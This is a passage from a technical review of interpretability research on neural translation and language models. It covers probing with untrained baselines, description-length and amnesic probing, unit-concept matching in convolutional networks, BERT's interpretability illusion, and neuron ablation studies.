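Besides testing the probe with random labels, researchers can probe a network with random weights to test whether training made any difference. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares LSTMs trained on several tasks, with data from the same source, to LSTMs left at their random starting weights. Zhang and Bowman probed for parts of speech and supertags, and repeated the probing with 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences.

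The table gives the percentage accuracy for an English–German translation encoder trained with attention on 5 million sentence pairs, and for one of the two untrained encoders. The lookup table assigns each word its most frequent tag.

| Probe training data | Source of prediction | Part of speech: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Supertag: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Translation encoder | 95.9 | 96.0 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
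| 100% | Untrained encoder | 93.7 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| 100% | Lookup table | 89.9 | 89.9 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| 1% | Translation encoder | 92.9 | 92.1 | 81.2 | 77.3 |
| 1% | Untrained encoder | 74.5 | 68.7 | 60.9 | 54.4 |
| 1% | Lookup table | 81.8 | 81.8 | 62.3 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all its data, layer 1 of the translation encoder beats the lookup table by 6.0 points on parts of speech. The untrained encoder beats it by 3.8 points, so almost two thirds of the improvement requires no training on translation. Someone who compared layer 1 only with the lookup table would attribute the whole improvement to that training.

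Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words. An untrained LSTM encoder still mixes the surrounding words into each vector, and a probe with enough examples can learn which mixtures go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a word a few positions away, and the untrained encoders did better than every trained one. So the trained encoders' advantage on tags cannot come from keeping more information about neighbouring words. With 1% of the probe data, which leaves much less to memorise, the untrained encoder fell below the lookup table, while the translation encoder stayed well above it.

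Results from the untrained encoders also weaken the 2017 suggestion by Belinkov and colleagues that the lower layer specialises in word structure. Parts of speech are easiest to predict from layer 1 in the random network too, by a wider gap than in the 2017 encoders, so the order of the layers may come partly from the LSTM architecture. Training closed the gap in this translation encoder.

Changing the amount of probe data can reverse the ranking of the translation encoder's layers. For supertags, layer 2 is ahead by 0.6 points with all the data but behind by 3.9 points with 1% of it.

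Even with the untrained baseline for comparison, probe accuracy differed between training tasks. Probes on a bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences reached 96.4% on parts of speech and 92.5% on supertags, slightly better than probes on the translation encoder trained on five times as many sentences.

### Amount of information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to selectivity in principle. They argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train if the aim is to estimate how much information a vector R carries about a tag T. A probe's expected prediction loss is never lower than H(T | R), the uncertainty about T that remains once R is known, so a probe with lower loss gives a closer estimate of the mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). They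 saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, which they considered part of knowing a language.

They then showed that BERT's vectors contain as much information about the tags T as the sentence S does, provided that no two sentences produce the same vectors. BERT computes the vectors from S, so they cannot contain more than S does. They also cannot contain less, because one could in principle recover S from them. Therefore I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S). The same argument applies to layer 1, layer 4 or a random network, as long as each keeps all sentences distinct. The proof ignores the limited precision of numbers in a computer, but it shows that "layer 1 contains more grammar" is usually the wrong claim. Such layers can still differ in how easily a probe extracts the grammar.

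Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements also show this. Before any probe is used, the part-of-speech tag of an English word has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on BERT's vectors reduced this to 0.23 bits, and a probe on word vectors that ignore the sentence reduced it to 0.39, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. In six of eleven languages the measured gain from context was zero or negative, which the theory rules out for perfect probes. They attributed these results to limited training data and called for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

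Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a measure that serves this purpose. Suppose one person has the vectors and their labels, and another has only the vectors. The measure is the number of bits the first person must send for the second to know every label. In one version, called online coding, the labels go out in blocks:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

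K is the number of possible labels and t₁ is the size of the first block. With 45 tags, each label in that block takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits to send. Both people then train the same probe, pᵢ, on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. A label takes 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 bits if the probe gave it 0.99. A pattern that the probe can learn from few examples therefore saves bits early.

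For parts of speech in ELMo, the total description length was 173 kilobits from the word vectors, 96 from layer 1 and 115 from layer 2. A second version, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe, gave 163, 85 and 103. Layer 1 has the shortest description in both versions, whereas selectivity ranks layer 2 above layer 1. The order by accuracy changed with the probe's random seed: layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The description lengths stayed well apart over five seeds.

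Voita and Titov also replaced the weights of ELMo's two layers with random matrices. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, each random layer needed 273 kilobits, while the trained ones needed 209 and 252. These layers differed only after training, whereas the layers of Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs differed even without it. The two studies randomised the weights in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. A baseline that uses one kind of random network is not evidence about the architecture in general.

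In the version that counts the probe in the description length, ELMo's layer 1 had the shorter description on all seven tasks, including semantic roles and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Accuracy favoured layer 2 on two of them, named entities and relations between nouns. So for ELMo, description length does not support the idea that meaning is easier to extract from higher layers. Translation encoders could differ, because ELMo was trained to predict words.

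### Removing a property and watching the output

None of these measures shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from BERT's vectors and checking how well the model still predicted words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, starts with a linear probe. If the probe relies on a direction w of length one, the projection replaces each vector h with h − (w · h)w. For w = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the probe can no longer use it to predict the property. They then train a new probe on the projected vectors, remove its directions too, and repeat until a linear probe does little better than always guessing the most common label.

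Removing many of a vector's 768 dimensions would do damage whatever they encoded, so the researchers compared the result with removing equally many random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy before removal was about 94%. The words were visible in the input, which is why it was so high. The main results from the top layer, with accuracies in per cent, were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
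|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could predict phrase boundaries with accuracy far above the 59% obtained by guessing, yet removing the information about them did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used that information in earlier layers. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property hurt performance.

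Removing a property from one layer at a time ranked the layers differently than probing did. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could extract that information accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, a probe scored above 80% at every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11, where it reduced performance by 41 points.

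These results are only approximate. The projection removes what a linear probe can find, but later layers sometimes recovered much of it. The projection may also remove correlated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of its three cases, random removal did more damage than nullspace projection. By the original study's rule, such a result is not evidence that the network uses the property. Mean projection and LEACE passed this check in all three cases, so they are better suited to repeating the layer experiments.

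*Tracking the Traces of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations* (Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Helsinki, applied projection to translation encoders and compared them with BERT. According to FoTran, the Helsinki project behind the work, translation encoders marked the passive on verbs, subjects and objects, while BERT seemed to mark it only on verbs. At every layer, projection made the vectors for active and passive, and for affirmative and negative, almost inseparable. But a projection learned on one dataset did not transfer well to another, so it may have captured features of the particular sentences as well as the grammar. The reported effect also doesn't show whether projection would have changed the translations.

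### Tests of use in 2025 and 2026

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also found a gap between probing and behaviour in language models. Across models of different types and sizes, the results of syntax probes failed to explain performance on tests of particular grammatical constructions.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) combined probing with intervention in two models trained on images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes could read the spatial property under study in both models. Changing the vectors along a single direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon but no reliable effect in BAGEL. In Chameleon, a probe using the full vector was about equally accurate at all layers, but the causal effect varied by layer, so probe accuracy alone may not show which layer matters most.

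*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) criticised reporting only the layer where an effect peaks. The two effects it compared peaked at different layers in all 13 models it examined. The paper reported the share of layers at which each effect held, and used activation patching to test separately for causation.

### Which results about translation layers hold up

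The finding that translation training makes grammar easier to extract is well supported. With 1% of the probe data, the trained encoder's first layer scored 18 percentage points higher than the untrained one's on parts of speech and 20 points higher on supertags. The improvement from word vectors to layer 1 is also well supported. With the same small sample, part-of-speech accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.9% in the translation encoder but fell from 79.1% to 74.5% in the untrained one.

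The order of the layers above the word vectors is much less certain for parts of speech. The gaps between these layers are small, an untrained LSTM can produce the same order, and changing the random seed reversed it in ELMo. Semantic tags gain up to one point in higher layers, which is no larger than those gaps, and none of the control-task, untrained-encoder or description-length experiments above included semantic tags.

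Larger phrases give stronger evidence that depth matters. Blevins and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting the label of the third phrase up from a word rose 11.2 points between layers 1 and 4, far more than the changes between seeds in ELMo. Some of this rise could come from the architecture, because Zhang and Bowman found that upper layers hold more information about distant words even without training. But supertags, which also depend on context, became harder to predict with depth in their untrained encoders, so the added information about distant words probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Probing an untrained four-layer encoder for the same phrase labels would show how much of the rise depends on training.

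Researchers have done little to test whether a translation system uses these properties at the layers where probes find them. They have zeroed single neurons in translation models, but this tests the importance of one neuron, not of a property spread over many. A direct test would remove the directions that encode part of speech from one encoder layer at a time and compare the loss in BLEU with the loss from removing the same number of random directions.

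## Units that respond to morphemes, words and phrases in convolutional networks

A probe uses all the units of a layer at once, so even a perfect score does not show what any single unit responds to. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) searched for the pieces of text that raise each unit's value most, in both translation encoders and text classifiers. They reported that more than 90% of the units in every layer were interpretable. Many of their examples are convincing, and some of the differences they found between layers are probably real. The 90% figure is much weaker evidence, because almost any unit would pass the test they used.

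### Four translators and three classifiers

All seven networks were convolutional and read text one character at a time. Four were ByteNet translation systems, whose encoder had 15 layers of 1,024 units (channels). One learned to translate English into German from Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings. The other three learned to translate English news into German, French and Czech.

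The classifiers were versions of VDCNN, an architecture that Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2016). They found that its performance improved with depth, up to 29 convolutional layers. Na and colleagues used a smaller version with four blocks, which had 64, 128, 256 and 512 units. One classifier sorted AG News stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Another labelled Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the third assigned DBpedia descriptions to 14 classes, such as film, village and company.

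The study numbers layers from 0, so the encoder layers run from 0 to 14 and the classifier blocks from 0 to 3. It leaves out the decoders and the classifiers' output layers, because these specialise in producing the output.

### Matching units with pieces of text

A convolutional unit has a value at every position in a sentence. Na and colleagues averaged these values to get one number for the whole sentence s:

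a(s) = (1/Z) Σₗ Aₗ(s)

Aₗ(s) is the unit's value at position l, and Z normalises the sum. The researchers ran every training sentence through the network and, for each unit, kept the ten sentences with the highest averages.

They then split these ten sentences into candidate concepts. A parser finds the phrases in each sentence, so "John hit the balls" yields seven candidates: the four words, "the balls", "hit the balls" and the whole sentence. A second program splits words into morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts, which adds "ball" and "s". A concept in this study is therefore a particular string of letters, such as "law", rather than an idea that different words could express.

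Next, they repeated each candidate until the text was as long as the average training sentence, so "the ball" became "the ball the ball the ball ...". They ran this text through the network and called the unit's mean activation, a(r), the degree of alignment between the unit and the candidate. For each unit, they kept the three candidates with the highest degree of alignment. The procedure needs no labels or further training, and it gives the same result every time.

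For unit 108, the method returned "legal", "law" and "legislative". The unit's top sentences include "This should be guaranteed by law", which fits, and "Animal feed must be safe for animal health", which contains none of them. In the top layer of a translation encoder, unit 690 matched "what", "who" and "where", which play similar grammatical roles, and unit 224 matched "sure", "know" and "aware". A unit in the lowest block of a classifier matched the years 1999, 1969 and 1992. That unit may simply respond to the characters "19", but unit 224's matches are harder to explain by spelling.

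Some units seem to respond to something broader than a particular morpheme, word or phrase. The sentences that most activated unit 244, in the top block of a classifier, were similar in tone but had hardly any wording in common. The method assigned the unit phrases such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". A reader can infer from these that the unit responds to negative opinions, but the method cannot produce that label.

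### Why the text has to be repeated

Na and colleagues tried several other ways to match concepts with units but rejected them because they favoured long phrases. One was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a candidate occurs in the unit's top sentences with how often it occurs in the whole corpus. In an invented example, the corpus has 100,000 sentences, and "law" occurs in 1,000 of them and in eight of the unit's ten top sentences. "Law" is therefore 0.8/0.01 = 80 times as common in the top sentences as in the corpus. A seven-word phrase that occurs only once in the corpus, in one of the top ten sentences, is 0.1/0.00001 = 10,000 times as common there, so it scores far higher than "law" even though the other nine sentences do not contain it.

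They also tried occlusion, which replaces a candidate with meaningless characters and measures how much the unit's value falls. Replacing "hit the ball" also removes "hit", so the longer phrase can score higher even if the unit responds only to "hit".

Averaging the unit's value over all training sentences that contain the candidate also fails, because it favors long, rare phrases. A long phrase that occurs only once, in a top sentence, receives that sentence's very high value, while "law" receives an average over many sentences, most of them less extreme. A larger corpus would solve the problem only if it contained every long phrase many times.

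The last alternative was to give the network each candidate only once, instead of repeating it so that all inputs have the same length. This again favours phrases, because they are longer and give the unit more to respond to.

### Concept selectivity

To measure how specifically a unit responds to its three concepts, Na and colleagues used concept selectivity:

Sel = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (max a(s) − min a(s))

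Here μ₊ is the unit's average value on text with its concepts, and μ₋ is its average on training sentences without them. The denominator is the unit's range over all training sentences. As an invented example, suppose a unit averages 0.70 on text with its concepts and 0.20 on sentences without them, and its values range from −0.10 to 0.90. Its concept selectivity is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.90 + 0.10) = 0.50. A unit whose average is about the same with and without its concepts scores about 0.

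The researchers calculated μ₊ from the repeated concepts, a single copy of each concept, training sentences containing at least one of the concepts, and random training sentences. On all seven datasets, average selectivity was highest for repeated concepts and lowest, near zero, for random sentences. Single copies and sentences containing a concept fell in between. Keeping one, five or ten concepts per unit instead of three hardly changed this pattern.

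The high score for repeated concepts was almost inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the concepts that gave the highest values when repeated. The score for repeated text can also exceed 1, because its denominator covers only training sentences. If the unit in the example averaged 1.40 on repeated text, its selectivity would be 1.20.

The score on real sentences is better evidence that units respond to their concepts in ordinary text. It is still biased, because the concepts came from the unit's top ten sentences and those sentences count towards μ₊. Ten sentences make little difference for a common word like "law", but they may be the only ones that contain a rare phrase. Scoring the concepts on sentences that were not used to choose them would have removed the bias.

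### Longer concepts in higher layers

Na and colleagues sorted the concepts into morphemes, single words and phrases of two to five words, a property they called granularity. The lowest layers had more morphemes and words and fewer phrases. They attributed this to the small window of characters that a unit in a low layer covers, which may be too short for a long phrase.

If that is the reason, the trend reflects the architecture more than what the network learned. An untrained convolutional network has the same windows, so it might show the same trend. The researchers had also rejected pointwise mutual information partly because it assigned long phrases to early layers, which they considered impossible. The objection was sensible, but it means their expectation about depth influenced their choice of method for studying it.

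In the translation encoders, granularity changed considerably between layers 0 and 4 but very little from layer 5 to layer 14. To find out why, Na and colleagues retrained ByteNet with different numbers of encoder layers. BLEU was clearly lower with fewer than four layers and hardly improved beyond six. Layer 5 is the sixth layer, so granularity and BLEU leveled off at about the same depth. Na and colleagues suggested that six layers are enough to encode the information needed for translation, in which case a smaller network could translate equally well.

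The match is suggestive, but there are other explanations. The BLEU scores come from separately trained networks, and a six-layer encoder may not compute the same things as the first six layers of a 15-layer one. Granularity is also a coarse measure. If a unit in layer 6 matches "the vote" and one in layer 12 matches "who knows", both count as two-word phrases, so the measure shows no change. The higher layers might also respond to phrase types, such as relative clauses, which no fixed string of five words can represent. Using probes, Blevins and colleagues found that the types of larger phrases were still getting easier to predict at the top of a recurrent translation encoder.

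### Closer meanings in higher layers

Concepts that share a unit also tended to be closer in meaning in higher layers. Na and colleagues represented each concept by a vector from pretrained word embeddings, in which words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. They measured the average distance between concepts on the same unit. This distance tended to shrink towards the top layers in all seven networks, and they checked the result with three sets of embeddings. They concluded that units in lower layers detect basic text patterns, while those in higher layers capture more abstract meaning.

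Longer concepts may explain part of this trend. In their related analysis of the top layers, the researchers represented a phrase by the average of its words' vectors. Averages of several vectors tend to lie closer together than single vectors, so if the comparison between layers used the same procedure, distances would shrink as phrases replaced words. Distances could also shrink because concepts overlap. If a unit matches both "disappointing" and "very disappointing", the two are close because they share a word. Neither effect would easily explain a further drop above layer 5 of the translation encoders, where granularity barely changes.

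Na and colleagues also counted how often pairs of concepts shared a unit, using the 30 concepts with the most units in each network's top layer. Concepts with similar meanings shared units more often in the classifiers than in the translation encoders, most clearly for DBpedia and AG News. This fits the tasks, since an AG News classifier can treat "football" and "tennis" alike but a translator cannot. The researchers judged the difference from heat maps and did not test it statistically, so its size is uncertain.

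They also found more distinct concepts in deeper layers. In the classifiers, this is at least partly because deeper layers have more units. With three concepts per unit, the lowest block can have at most 192 distinct concepts and the highest can have 1,536. The translation encoders have 1,024 units in every layer, so the number of units cannot explain an increase there.

### Which concepts get the most units

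Many units matched words typical of the data or the task. Units often matched "vote", "propose" and "environment" in the Europarl encoder, "worst", "2 stars" and "awful" in the Yelp classifier, and "film", "ship" and "school" in the DBpedia classifier. Na and colleagues proposed that a concept gets more units if it is frequent in the training data or needed for the task.

They tested the first idea by correlating the number of units per concept with the concept's frequency. For the second, they replaced each occurrence of a concept with meaningless characters and measured the change in the average loss, the error that training reduces. Their printed formula subtracts the loss after the replacement from the original loss, which would give an important concept a negative score, but their explanation implies the opposite order. The number of units had a correlation of 0.732 with frequency and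 0.492 with the effect on loss. The main text gives these figures for the top layer of the AG News classifier, but according to an appendix, the analysis used the English–French translation system. In the appendix, they also report close relationships on the other datasets.

The two correlations are not independent, because the researchers averaged the change in loss over all training sentences, including those without the concept. Suppose "goal" occurs in 10% of sentences and "referee" in 1%, and removing either raises the loss by 0.2 in the sentences where it occurs. The average effect is 0.02 for "goal" and 0.002 for "referee". The network depends equally on both when they are present, but "goal" scores ten times as high because it is more common.

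The method itself could also produce part of the correlation with frequency. Candidates come only from each unit's top ten sentences, and common words are more likely than rare ones to appear there. Common words therefore have more chances to be matched with a unit, whatever the units respond to. Comparing concepts of equal frequency would test more directly whether important ones get more units.

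### What the 90% figure measures

The 90% figure depends on a definition in an appendix of the study. A unit counts as interpretable if

max a(s) < max a(r)

where s ranges over all training sentences and r over the unit's repeated candidates. At least one repeated candidate must therefore activate the unit more strongly than every sentence in the training data. More than 90% of units passed in every layer of every network. Na and colleagues reasoned that if a varied sentence activates a unit more than any repeated concept does, the unit is not sensitive to the concept.

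Repeating the word that a unit responds to most strongly can easily produce a high score, because a sentence's score is an average over its words and repetition removes the words with lower values. Suppose, for simplicity, that a unit's value at each word depends on that word alone and that all texts have the same length. If the unit's top sentence is "The new law protects patients", with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.0 on the five words, that sentence scores 0.3, while "law" repeated five times scores 0.9.

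The same thing happens with any values, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Every word in the top sentence is a candidate, so the strongest word is always available to repeat. The unit fails only if all these words have exactly the same value. A simplified unit with random weights would almost certainly pass too.

Real units in these networks cover windows of characters that can span several words, so some may fail the test, such as a unit that responds to a particular sequence of different words. But the example shows that we should expect a high pass rate even if the units have learned nothing recognisable. It also helps explain why short concepts dominate in the lower layers. If a unit covers only a few characters, repeating the best word usually activates it more strongly than repeating a phrase that contains that word.

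The number of candidates also makes the test easier to pass. Ten sentences of 20 words contain up to 200 different words, as well as morphemes and phrases, and only the best of these has to pass. But the candidates come only from the top sentences, so the three concepts exclude any string that would activate the unit more strongly but does not occur in those sentences.

Na and colleagues did not compare their trained networks with untrained ones. Zhang and Bowman's results for untrained recurrent encoders show how much such a comparison can matter. If 90% of the units in an untrained ByteNet also passed the test, the figure would reflect the test and not the effect of training.

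A unit can also pass without being understandable to a person, because the criterion does not require its three concepts to have anything in common. A unit that fails may still respond to a pattern. One such unit had top sentences full of commas, which the search for morphemes, words and phrases did not pick up as a concept. Another unit that failed had no visible pattern, and the researchers suggested that it might be a dead unit, one that responds to nothing in particular.

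### What filters in simple text classifiers detect

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, had studied smaller networks that are easier to analyze. These had one convolutional layer, which took words as input instead of characters, and classified film, electronics and business reviews as positive or negative. Each filter corresponds to a unit in the other study, and the classifier used only the filter's highest value in the review.

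A filter in such a network scores each word in its window based on the word and its position, then adds up the scores. One filter from the electronics classifier gave "is surprisingly good" a total of 2.30 + 4.32 + 2.80 = 9.42. For "is not good", the total was 2.30 − 3.40 + 2.80 = 1.70. The filter responds to praise and gives large negative scores to words that cancel it. A search for text that raises a unit's value, like the one Na and colleagues used, cannot find these negative scores.

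A single filter can also detect unrelated types of phrase. One filter in the business-review classifier responded to phrases like "was super intriguing" and also to phrases beginning with "go wrong". Most reviewers who write "go wrong" mean that one can't go wrong with something, so both types indicate a positive review. The last word contributes most of the score in phrases like "was super intriguing", while the first two words do in the "go wrong" phrases. Jacovi and colleagues found the two groups by clustering all the phrases that scored above a threshold. The "go wrong" group made up only 17% of these phrases, so it could easily be absent from a short list of the highest-scoring ones.

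They set the threshold for each filter at the lowest value above which the classifier's decision agreed with the filter's preferred label at least 75% of the time. On film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values that reached the output stage, and the classifier became slightly more accurate, so it did not need those values. Na and colleagues averaged over all positions, which includes many weak responses of this kind, although later layers in their deeper networks might still use them.

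Jacovi and colleagues also found that a filter can score an artificial combination of words higher than any natural phrase. The top natural phrase for one filter was "still working perfect", with a score of 6.42. Choosing the highest-scoring word for each position separately gave "saves delight invaluable", with a score of 9.00. Over all the filters in the electronics classifier, the best natural phrases scored 30% less than the best possible combinations. Some of the highest-scoring words rarely or never appeared in that position next to other high-scoring words in real text. Training did not need to lower these words' scores, so Jacovi and colleagues considered the scores essentially random.

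"Law law law law" is also unlike anything in the training data. A unit may respond to it because the unit learned to respond to the word, or because of an arbitrary weight whose effect never showed on real sentences. Na and colleagues' selectivity scores on real sentences help distinguish the two, but their criterion for interpretability relies entirely on repeated text.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

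Top-activating sentences can also mislead when the text is natural. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran more than 600,000 English sentences through BERT and recorded the activations of the final layer's 768 units at the special position that stands for the whole sentence. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, passages from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

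Unit 221's top sentences from the Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages described events and began with a date, and those from the novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each collection suggested a clear but different interpretation of the unit. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion.

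To see how common it was, they showed pairs of annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a unit, others contained the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all the units), and the rest contained random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
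|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. But random directions produced patterns as often as units did, so a clear pattern in the top sentences does not show that a unit has a special role. The units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

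Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content have similar vectors, so the most extreme ones in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, which is why each yields its own pattern. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, sometimes seeing several in the same direction.

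Some units did track the same words in all four collections. The researchers counted how often each of 915 common words occurred at five levels of a unit's value. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the levels for 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and words. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs, which is far more than chance would produce. One collection is therefore not enough to identify the stable interpretations.

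Na and colleagues searched for each network's concepts only in that network's own training data. Their method checks each candidate concept with new input, which reading top sentences does not do, but the candidates still come from one collection. A Europarl unit labelled "law" might receive another label on news or fiction, though "law" could still be accurate for parliamentary speeches, the only text the network had learned to translate. Applying the method to the Europarl encoder with news sentences would test whether the labels change, and applying it to random mixtures of units would show whether single units are special. The BERT results cannot answer either question for ByteNet, because they come from a different architecture and mainly from its final layer, with only an informal look at layers 2 and 7.

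Researchers have since used "interpretability illusion" for a separate problem with methods that intervene on selected directions within a layer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition.

### Human ratings of units in image models

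Na and colleagues did not test whether people could use their concepts to predict what a unit does. Vision researchers have run such tests and mostly found no clear link between depth and interpretability. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units in nine image models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

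For most of the models, a layer's position did not substantially predict how well people did. It was a strong predictor only for two models trained on 400 million examples with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text. The researchers suggested that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. These results don't suggest that units generally become easier to understand with depth, although image models may differ from text models.

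The test was also easy, because the two new images were the most and least activating in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used images from the 99th percentile of a unit's values in two of the models, performance dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise the extremes without understanding the unit's overall behaviour. Concepts taken from the ten sentences that most activate a unit could have the same limitation.

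Even the 80% overstates how much people understood. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. Participants still scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, because they could often rule out the wrong image from the weakly activating examples. Adjusting for these baselines reversed the order of the two models. If the baseline also varies between layers, it could hide a trend with depth or create a false one.

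Colin and colleagues designed tests without this shortcut. Participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, because single units in vision models often respond to several unrelated things. The main study covered only the last layer of each of six models, so it doesn't show how the results vary with depth. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but located them less accurately than those of any other model.

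A similar test would suit the text networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as the share of correct predictions people make with it minus the share they make without it. For a ByteNet unit, participants could choose which of two new sentences gives the unit a higher value, with or without seeing the unit's three concepts. The sentences should cover the whole range of the unit's values, and some of the units should come from an untrained encoder.

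Testing all 15,360 units of one encoder in this way would require very many human judgements, but automated scoring might make it practical. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), current systems have a language model describe a feature and then score the description by how well it supports predictions about the feature. One of them, Delphi, reduced the cost by a factor of about 150. Comparing such scores for a trained and an untrained ByteNet could show whether training makes units easier to describe, and at which layers.

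## Single neurons that translation and sentiment models depend on

Na and colleagues matched the units, or neurons, of convolutional translators with words and phrases, but did not test whether the translators needed them. Two studies of recurrent networks came closer to testing this. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) removed neurons from translation encoders and changed the values of others to alter the translation. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found that one neuron in a language model classified film reviews by sentiment almost as well as the full vector of neurons.

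### Finding neurons that recur in other networks

Bau and colleagues assumed that if translation requires a certain kind of information, networks trained separately should develop similar neurons for it. They trained 18 networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated from English, three each into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The other three were English autoencoders. The three networks for each language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences. All had two LSTM layers of 500 neurons, used attention and computed word vectors from spelling.

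The researchers treated each neuron as the list of its values over the words of a text, and ranked the neurons of each network in four ways. Maximum correlation gives neuron i the score

MaxCorr(i) = max |ρ(xᵢ, yⱼ)|

where xᵢ is the neuron's list of values, yⱼ is the list of any neuron in any other network, and ρ is the correlation between them. Minimum correlation finds the best match in each of the other networks separately, then keeps the lowest of these correlations. Suppose there are two other networks, and a neuron's best matches in them correlate with it at 0.9 and 0.3. Its maximum-correlation score is 0.9 and its minimum-correlation score is 0.3. A neuron with matches of 0.6 in both networks scores 0.6 on both measures, so it ranks lower by maximum correlation and higher by minimum correlation.

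The regression ranking predicts a neuron's value from all 500 neurons of another network, and ranks the neuron higher when the error is smaller. It can therefore detect information that one network holds in a single neuron and another spreads over many. The last ranking uses SVCCA to order directions, rather than single neurons, by how closely they match between networks.

### Translation quality after removal

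To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, set the chosen neurons to zero at every source position, and had the decoder translate from the result. In an English–Spanish network, zeroing the top 10% of neurons (50 neurons) lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 10% lowered it by 2 to 3. The three neuron rankings gave similar results. With SVCCA, removing only the top 1% of directions (five directions) lowered the score by about 15 points. Most of the top SVCCA directions track the identity of the current word, and a decoder can hardly translate without that information.

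Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, tested whether some neurons match well across networks and do more damage when set to zero simply because their values vary a lot, whatever they encode. They first ranked neurons with their own maximum-correlation method. Zeroing the top 50, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, and zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. When they ranked neurons by variance or by distance from the mean instead, fewer than 10% of the top 50 were the same, and zeroing neurons in those orders did less damage.

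Setting a neuron to zero can also give the decoder false information. One neuron that Dalvi and colleagues examined has a strongly negative value at the start of a sentence, a value near zero in the middle and a positive value at the end. Setting it to zero everywhere therefore marks every word as mid-sentence. Some of the drop in BLEU may come from this effect, and replacing each value with one from another sentence might do less harm.

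### Neurons for position, parentheses and tense

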